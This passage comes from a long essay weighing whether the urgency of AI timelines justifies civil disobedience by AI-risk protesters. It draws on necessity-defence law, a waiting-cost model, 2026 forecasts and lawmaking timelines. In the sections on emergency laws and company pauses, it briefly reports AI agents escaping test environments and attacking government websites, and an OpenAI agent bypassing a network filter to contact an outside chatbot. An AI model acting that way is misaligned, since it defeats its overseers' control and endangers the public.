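Critics of the urgency argument can object that nothing is about to happen. Most American states apply a similar test to self-defence, allowing force only against an imminent attack. They also require the force to be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would do. In *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), the philosopher Fritz Allhoff asks why a victim should have to meet both conditions. If only force will save her, making her wait until an attack is imminent may leave her with no defence.

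The legal scholar Paul Robinson illustrated the problem with a ship whose crew finds a slow leak soon after leaving port. The captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The ship will not be in danger of sinking for two days, but by then it will be too far out to reach the shore. If the crew must wait until the danger is imminent, a mutiny will come too late to save them. *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement* (Christopher 2022) quotes Robinson's own rule, under which a victim who cannot safely wait may act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively".

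The same point applies to self-defence. A kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill him in a week, and brings him food each morning. On the second morning the killing is not imminent, but few people would say that the prisoner must pass up his chance to fight his way out and wait until the kidnapper comes to kill him.

American law has moved some way towards this view. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that some states have followed, the test is whether force is "immediately necessary". Its drafters explain that a person may disable an attacker who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, even though the attack will come later. Allhoff would go further and let necessity override imminence altogether. He also quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who justified self-defence partly by arguing that a later court case cannot adequately remedy a violent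 injury. Protesters who expect AI to arrive before Congress acts make much the same complaint about legislation.

These cases are a reply to the objection that nothing is about to happen. The deadline for acting is the last date on which action can still work, and that may be long before the harm. If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, people have to start working for it at least two years before the dangerous system arrives.

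But the cases also assume most of what AI protesters have to prove. The leak is real, the captain has refused, no higher authority is within reach, and turning round will save the ship. A court dealt with a less tidy version in *United States v. Ashton* (1834). The crew of a 29-year-old ship found a leak as they left port and asked the captain to go back for repairs. He declined, but promised to return if the leak grew worse. After a gale and a night at the pumps they asked again, and he declined again. The judge said the crew were fully justified in insisting on a return if the ship was clearly unseaworthy, but guilty if it was clearly seaworthy, even if they had made an honest mistake.

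The sailors had therefore asked twice before they defied the captain, and they bore the legal risk of being wrong about the ship. Protesters might reasonably expect more tolerance for an honest mistake, because a sit-in does far less harm than a mutiny. But they have less excuse for not asking first, because they can appeal to hundreds of legislators and the public, while the sailors could appeal only to their captain.

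The most dangerous use of the argument is in war. *Defending Imminence*, by the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, begins with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which over seventy percent of Americans supported and the average American regarded as justified self-defence. Inspectors never found the stockpiles of weapons that were supposed to make waiting too risky. Christopher, who wants to broaden or abolish the imminence requirement, still thinks imminence is useful as evidence. An attacker reaching for his gun leaves little doubt that force is necessary. When the harm is years away, that evidence is missing, and people need some other reason to believe they must act now.

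The hostage case also leaves open which morning the hostage should act. If every breakfast offers an equally good chance of escape, he loses nothing by waiting a few days, and the police may find him in the meantime. But if the kidnapper may stop coming, he could lose his chance to escape by waiting. Under Robinson's rule, he may act as early as he needs to but no earlier, so he has to work out what he would lose by waiting. A protester deciding whether to try lawful steps first has to do the same.

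### What waiting costs

Suppose civil disobedience has probability p of working and, if it works, takes S months to produce protection, such as a law in force. Trying lawful steps first delays its start by w months.

If the AI arrives before month S, the protest comes too late whether or not the group waited. If the AI arrives after month S + w, the protest is in time either way. The delay matters only when the AI arrives between those two dates, so

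cost of waiting = p × (probability that the AI arrives between month S and month S + w).

In an invented example, disobedience takes 24 months to produce protection, the group could first spend 12 months on lawful steps, and disobedience has a 10% chance of working. For three invented forecasts, the table shows how many percentage points taking the lawful steps first would subtract from the chance that disobedience produces protection before the AI arrives.

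| Forecast | AI arrives by month 24 | AI arrives by month 36 | Arrives in between | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | 5% | 8% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| Middling timeline | 40% | 60% | 20% | 2 points |
| Very short timeline | 90% | 95% | 5% | 0.5 points |

Past a certain point, shorter timelines weaken the case for acting now. A protester loses the most by waiting if she holds the middle forecast. The protester with the very short timeline is the most alarmed, but she loses only a quarter as much, because nine times out of ten the AI arrives before her protest could have worked.

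She could reply that by waiting she loses a larger share of her chance of success on the short forecast. If she starts today, that chance is 1% (a 10% chance that there is time, and a 10% chance of success if there is), and waiting halves it. Waiting reduces it from 6% to 4% on the middle forecast, and only from 9.5% to 9.2% on the long one. That is true, but half of a very small chance is still very small, and the trespass has to be justified by how much it raises her chance of success.

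The figures also assume that the AI will do catastrophic harm unless protection is in place. If the chance of that is only one in five, the figures all shrink to a fifth, and the 2 points on the middle forecast become 0.4.

Protesters may answer that even a fraction of a percentage point matters enormously when the harm is extinction. With eight billion people alive, 0.3 points corresponds to 24 million expected deaths, far more harm than any trespass does. But the 0.3 figure comes from the long timeline, so this answer depends on the size of the danger, not the deadline. The same multiplication would also favour acts far more harmful than a sit-in, including the sabotage on the forum user's list, so anyone who relies on it needs a separate reason to rule those acts out.

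Waiting can also help, because a group might use the year to recruit members, build alliances and collect a record of refusals. Brownlee cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that successful non-violent movements keep growing in size and diversity. If a year of preparation raised the chance of success from 10% to 15%, the overall chance on the middling forecast would be 6% whether the group started now (10% of 60%) or waited (15% of the remaining 40%). On the long forecast, waiting would raise the overall chance from 9.5% to 13.8%. Only the protester with the very short timeline would do better to start at once, by a quarter of a percentage point.

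The lawful attempt may also succeed, and then nobody would have to break the law. But if lobbying has, say, a 5% chance of producing protection before the AI arrives, a group does not have to wait to find out whether it works. It can lobby and blockade in the same year and keep the 5% chance without the delay. Ellen recommends lawful steps in *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, including lawsuits, complaints to regulators and meetings with politicians, so at least one of Stop AI's founders does not think that protesters have to choose.

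If the group can lobby and blockade at the same time, the case for waiting depends on whether the blockade damages the lobbying. Suppose that legislators refuse to meet campaigners whom they associate with arrests, and the chance of success falls from 5% to 2%. That loss of 3 percentage points would outweigh the 2 points that, under the middling forecast, the group gains by not waiting. If the arrests instead make legislators take the subject more seriously, and the chance rises to 7%, the group gains both from the blockade's effect on lobbying and from not waiting. In either case, the lawful steps are still required, because a group that says it has no time to lobby before a blockade can still lobby during it.

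A blockade may also set the cause back. In the discussion under *Why aren't we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience)*, a commenter warned of a "unilateralist's curse". When any one of many people can carry out a risky act alone, the person most optimistic about it is the one who acts, so it may happen even though most of the group rightly judged it harmful. The commenter feared that a blockade of OpenAI might make its engineers hostile to safety work, polarise the public and make worries about AI look crazy, and suggested consulting a larger group and listening to the objections. That would delay a protest by perhaps a few weeks, which would matter little on any of the three forecasts.

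### When the protest needs the same legislature

The calculation treats disobedience as something that either works or fails after S months. But most indirect disobedience works through other people's decisions. The forum user who proposed a campaign of direct action expected disruption to bring publicity and moral outrage, then change what the public would consider, and finally change the law, for example through a moratorium. The commenter who objected thought "direct action" was a terrible name for such an indirect method.

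A sit-in meant to produce a law still depends on the legislature to pass it. Protesters have just called that legislature too slow, so the sit-in faces the same delay as a petition.

The most serious difficulty inside the argument is a tension between two of its premises, that Congress cannot act in time and that a sit-in would help. The more firmly a protester insists on the first, the harder it is to see what her sit-in could achieve. If she replies that Congress can move quickly under pressure, she has to explain why lawful pressure, such as a very large permitted march, would not be enough. She can hold both premises only if breaking the law adds a kind of pressure that lawful protest cannot.

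Brownlee's house fire has the same problem. She writes that in a crisis we should at the very least shout for help. A sit-in is much more like shouting than like putting out the fire, and shouting saves the house only if the fire brigade can get there before it burns down. In another of Robinson's examples, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a forest fire is moving towards a town of 10,000 people, and someone burns a cornfield in its path to create a firebreak. Unlike a sit-in, the burnt field stops the fire without anyone having to be persuaded.

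Stop AI planned to plead the necessity defence after its sit-in. In assessing that defence, courts in the District of Columbia and many other places also ask whether the defendant's act was reasonably designed to actually prevent the harm (Vachon and Hamilton, 2024).

Protesters can reply that disobedience speeds the legislature up. Much of the time a law takes is spent waiting for anyone to start on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI bill would wait 30 months for a committee to take it up and then need 18 months of drafting, voting and preparation for enforcement. If a wave of sit-ins cut the wait to 6 months, the law would arrive after 24 months instead of 48. It is reasonable to expect disobedience to have this effect, since arrests attract reporters, and reporters ask politicians questions. Brownlee similarly writes that activists who step just beyond the law are more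 likely to be heard. But sit-ins can do much less to shorten the 18 months of work, so the reply helps someone who expects dangerous AI in three years but not someone who expects it in one.

Historical cases give some support to both sides. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat in December 1955, and the boycott that followed led to a Supreme Court ruling against bus segregation within about a year. The Canadian doctor Henry Morgentaler, who openly performed illegal abortions, waited much longer. Three juries had acquitted him by 1976, but Canada's Supreme Court didn't strike down the abortion law until his second case there, in 1988. Brownlee reports Chenoweth's view that successful movements tend to take years. The Parks and Morgentaler campaigns both ended in court, where judges could strike down an unjust law without waiting for a legislature. Protesters against AI cannot easily win this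 way, because they don't object to the trespass laws they break.

They can also reply that their protest is aimed at the companies, which can stop without an act of Congress. This reply helps people with very short timelines most. Suppose a campaign against companies could work in 3 months instead of 24, and the AI has a 15% chance of arriving by month 3 and a 70% chance by month 15. Even if the campaign had only a 2% chance of working, delaying it by a year would lower the chance of succeeding before the AI arrives by 1.1 percentage points. That is more than twice what the protester with the very short timeline lost by delaying a protest aimed at legislation, although the campaign is only a fifth as likely to work.

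The 2% is the doubtful number here. A company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue, which is why the Future of Life Institute's letter called for all the main developers to pause, and for governments to impose a pause if they refused. A physical blockade also lasts only as long as people can return to it. Stop AI's members planned to go back to OpenAI's gate after each arrest until a court kept them in custody. The blockade would then end unless others kept taking their place.

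The companies' own staff are a more promising audience. Chenoweth finds that movements tend to succeed once they win over people inside the institutions they oppose, and AI companies cannot quickly replace their best researchers. When one resigns, the work slows that week, whether or not Congress acts. But a researcher may be as willing to read a leaflet as to listen to a protester chained to the door, and if the forum commenter is right about OpenAI's engineers, that kind of protest could make her less willing to listen.

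## AI forecasts set against the pace of lawmaking

Two of the four premises are that dangerous AI may arrive by a certain date and that lawful steps will probably not produce protection before then. Forecasters differ by more than twenty years about the arrival date, and some changed their estimates sharply in November 2026. The time lawmaking takes is easier to measure.

### The newest forecasts

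The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group revises its estimates every few months. Until recently it concentrated on the automated coder, a milestone it says has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone, the date by which he thinks it has a 50% chance of having arrived, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

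At that point the forecasts relied on "time horizons", which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it fails half the time. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, so in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

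They like the uplift method best, and its simplest version fits on one line. They assume that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at a steady rate. Then

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

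That date depends heavily on the starting figures, which are uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and the group's adjusted reading of their surveys gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. On those figures, the automated coder would arrive in about nine months, around the middle of 2027. METR's study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the true figure was higher because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the uplift today is 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other estimates are right, the date is May 2029. One reader also questioned the approach itself, because an AI that makes human coders twenty times faster may still achieve nothing without them.

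Brendan Halstead published the clearest percentages in the August update. Using the group's model, he got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

In November the group switched to more advanced milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. They use the term for a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

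Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In 2020, its forecasters had thought the second milestone was about fifty years away. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the institute's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

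| Forecast | Milestone | Method | Central date or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Model using METR's time horizons | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Model using time horizons, uplift and revenue | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Several extrapolations, mostly from METR's findings | Likely in 2027 |
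| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | As above, plus judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | About 1,800 public forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | About 1,900 public forecasters | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | Expert panel | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

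### What changed in November

Lifland and colleagues say that a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research influenced them more than anything else. A METR team spent 11 weeks on the study, from August to October 2026, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team looked at internal performance data, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

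Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubling is a big change, though it may sound modest for such a large change in the forecasts. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose software once supplied 60 points of every 100 and computing power the other 40. For total progress to double to 200 points while computing power still supplies 40, software has to supply 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

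Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up. A software speed-up of two to three times therefore requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and the remaining ones take more work. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

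The pace of progress from here depends on whether the acceleration compounds, with better AI making the researchers faster still. If nothing interrupts this, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If good ideas become scarce quickly enough, or experiments need more computing power than the company can buy, progress could settle at a higher but steady pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

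The main figure is also uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A figure of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything unusual has happened, while 2.9 would mean that even the November forecasts may be too cautious. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than the rest of a researcher's job.

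Some readers of the report reacted less strongly than the AI Futures Project. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman researcher in 2027 was slightly less than 50% likely. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

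### Different definitions and real disagreement

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are asked different questions. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires a system that can, among other things, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. Its question on the first general AI system also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The two forecast dates are four years apart, although many of the same people probably answered both questions.

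The wording of a question can change an AI forecast by decades. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about machines being able to fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. A forecast that depends so much on wording is a weak basis for a deadline.

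However, differing definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project's forecasts are so much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's top-expert milestone is at least as demanding, yet its forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028. The institute's figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), if the panel's medians can be combined this way.

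Part of this difference may come from when the forecasters answered. The institute's panel finished months before METR published its report, and Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 until he read it. The panel might have changed its forecast too, though probably not by twenty years. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies moved as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation, a pause or a shortage of money should choose a later date, even if they accept the rest of its model.

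The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether automated research speeds itself up and how easily skill at checkable tasks carries over to messier work. The AI Futures Project expects both to happen quickly. Someone who expects either to happen slowly can accept METR's figure of 1.9 and still think AGI is decades away.

### Track records

At first, AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on the method.

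Those averages include a large miss. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that uplift, the measure closest to AI doing useful research, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted by then. The average was higher mainly because of benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Lifland has said that an earlier version of the group's model, which forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, now looks less accurate than his own guess of 2030.

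The group interprets METR's report as showing that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. By that estimate, reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure where it had been furthest behind. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timelines, had given this less than a 4% chance.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also underestimated AI progress. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough, which may still prove right. But its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* admits a clear error about software tasks whose results are easy to check. AI's time horizon on these was expected to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and it was around twenty times as long. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed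 up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have therefore been wrong in both directions, sometimes within the same year. These tests all concern benchmarks, revenue or uplift, but some predictions of human-level AI itself have also failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both dates passed without such AI. None of the dates in the table of forecasts above has passed yet, so nobody can say how accurate those forecasts are. The estimates are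 also unstable. In less than three months, Lifland's median moved by about three years, which is more time than many of the laws discussed below took to pass.

### Warnings from the companies

Protesters can also quote the companies. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the current trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that AI could get there in "the several years that it can take Congress to act". Amodei heads a company that protesters want to shut down, yet his claim is very nearly their third premise. He drew a different conclusion from it and asked for legislation.

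In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Cotra reports that Anthropic also told investors, before its shares began trading, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. From her reading of METR's findings, she thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

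A company has reasons to exaggerate. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A warning that AI will soon do the work of a country of geniuses also advertises AI. The statement to investors deserves somewhat more weight than an essay because a company can face legal claims if it misleads shareholders, but the statement may also have appealed to investors.

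Anthropic's earlier forecasts are also a reason for some caution. The company had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Anyone will be able to check the prediction within a few months.

### From proposal to binding law

The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, has been slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that protesters worry about, began to apply in August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal.

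That figure slightly overstates how long the relevant part took, because the Commission's proposal did not include these duties. The European Parliament adopted its version of them in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and they began to apply 26 months later.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have taken longer still. They were due in August 2026, but a week before that date an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The EU took about eight months to agree on the amendment, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025.

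American states have moved faster, but their laws require less. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it within seven months of its introduction in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The following January its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in about three months. The governor signed it about six months later, and it takes effect in January 2027.

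| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Duties apply | Proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Just under 1 year |
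| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law, so the very short time for SB 53 in this table understates how long the process took. Almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53, the weaker bill, took effect. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act stops a company from training a more powerful model, so a protester who wants a ban should expect to wait longer than these two laws took.

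In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in Congress to ban AI too powerful for people to control. At the end of November, Amodei set out principles for a milder law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include independent tests, let the government block unsafe models, and perhaps make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable.

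### Emergency laws

Legislatures can act much faster when they are frightened. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and President George W. Bush signed it within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2020 British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act, which had more than a hundred sections, and it received royal assent six days later.

So the several years that Amodei mentions depend on priorities as much as procedure. If most members of Congress came to believe that a superhuman researcher was a few months away, they could probably pass a law in time. But in both cases legislators were reacting to a visible disaster that was already killing people, whereas opponents of AI fear one that would leave no chance to respond afterward.

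A smaller accident might frighten legislators first. Several incidents in 2026 could have done so, when AI agents escaped test environments and attacked government websites. But by mid-November the Trump administration had still declined to pursue large-scale regulation, partly for fear of falling behind China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

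### Orders, lawsuits and company pauses

The government can sometimes restrict AI without a new law. President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over public records. Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access, and that a few weeks later the letter was about to face its first test in court. The administration has also begun to decide which models companies may release. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy complains that officials set up this process without legislation or any legal authority. The group objects to the secrecy and missing oversight, but its account also shows how quickly an administration can restrict AI when it wants to.

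Courts can also act quickly, since a judge can issue a temporary order long before a trial. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five companies in San Francisco (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They want a court to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. They also cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

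Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times, the motion was still pending in mid-November. Two months without a ruling is slow for an emergency order but much faster than passing a statute. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

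The companies have acted fastest. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, one of its agents bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause training of its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported that month. It said it would not resume until it had additional safeguards.

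Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also began waiting 14 days after training each model before using it for research on the next one, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment.

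These pauses show that a company can stop within a week but can resume just as quickly. A six-week delay is also short compared with the differences between forecasts of when the technology will arrive.

### Which forecasts leave too little time

A reasonable guess is that a binding American law on frontier AI development would take two to four years to come into effect. That is longer than SB 53 took, which requires far less of the companies, and a little shorter than the European rules on general-purpose models took. If work began in December 2026, the law would take effect between December 2028 and December 2030. The table compares those dates with the published forecasts and marks a law as too late if the milestone is more likely than not to come first.

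| Forecast | Law in force December 2028 | Law in force December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | Too late | Too late |
| Automated coder, 60% by January 2030 (Halstead in August) | No published figure | Too late |
| Weakly general AI, August 2028 (Metaculus) | Too late by four months | Too late |
| First general AI system, October 2032 (Metaculus) | In time | In time by 22 months |
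| AGI, 2050 if before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | In time | In time |

Even a law that moved as quickly as SB 53 would take effect only at the end of 2027, after most of the dates that the group's methods produce in the November forecast. Only an emergency law, a court order or a decision by the companies would be fast enough. Stop AI puts its point of no return at roughly the milestone being forecast, so a member who accepts the forecast has good grounds for the third premise.

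The two other rows marked "too late" support her case less, because an automated coder or a weakly general AI could arrive without any catastrophe. The law would still be in time if the danger came a few years later. Halstead's figures do help estimate the risk of waiting, which depends on the chance that AI arrives during the delay. His probability of arrival rises by 20 percentage points between January 2030 and January 2035, or about four points a year on average. Most forecasters publish only a median, which is not enough for that calculation.

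The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If the companies paused for a year and every forecast date slipped by a year, the median would move from September 2027 to September 2028, still three months before the two-year law. With two such pauses, the law would come first. A protester who uses the forecast has to say how likely she thinks a slowdown is, especially if her own protest aims to cause one.

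Work on a law may also have already begun. Casar and Sanders have a bill, and if Congress took it up seriously in early 2027, part of the usual wait would be over. That would help a protester who expects the danger in 2029, but it would probably come too late for one who expects it next summer.

A bill also has to pass. If a ban has only a one-in-five chance in Congress, lawful steps will probably fail even on the institute's forecast, and the third premise is true even for someone who expects AGI in 2050. In that case, the obstacle is political opposition rather than lack of time. Lack of time makes the premise true only if the dangerous milestone is likely to arrive before about the end of 2028, or before the end of 2030 if the law takes four years. Among these forecasts, only the AI Futures Project's November estimates clearly put a milestone that dangerous so early.

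## The reply that contested forecasts cannot license skipping lawful steps

Critics of the urgency argument can accept that the AI Futures Project's November forecast may be right. They argue that when informed people disagree this much about a date, nobody should break the law because of it before trying lawful means.

### Acting on a contested estimate

People disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they still need a common policy on it. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats this situation as normal in politics. He doesn't expect better arguments to end the disagreement, so he thinks a society needs a way of deciding that respects people on every side. Waldron thinks majority voting does this because it counts each person's view equally. He was writing mainly about rights, but the idea also applies to risks. A citizen who puts the chance of catastrophe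 at 1% has as much right to a say as one who puts it at 50%. If the more worried citizen acts as though the majority already accepted her estimate, she gives her own view more weight than other citizens' views.

In *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that fairness gives people a reason to accept lost votes, because voting is a compromise. Everyone would like to have the final word, but nobody can expect the others to grant it, so in a vote each person gives up the same claim. Singer still accepts disobedience as "a plea for reconsideration", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and as a way to win a hearing for a view that the public has not properly considered. He objects when protesters try to coerce the majority.

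AI protesters have proposed both kinds of disobedience. After a sit-in that ends in arrests, the company reopens and legislators remain free to ignore the protest. But if Stop AI's plan to end AGI by repeatedly barricading offices worked, a small group would have settled the question for everybody, including the citizen who puts the risk at 1% and is hoping for a new cancer drug. The argument from authority is strong against that plan but fairly weak against a sit-in.

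The blockade of OpenAI in February 2025 is harder to judge. Police told the protesters that they could continue from a public pavement a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, and prosecutors said they refused to move. If they only wanted to be heard, the pavement might seem good enough. Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a jury later convicted over the blockade, said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm", as IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports. Press coverage gives her some support. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to come when she and about 20 other members of Stop AI held a lawful press conference before her trial, but the British press reported her jail term.

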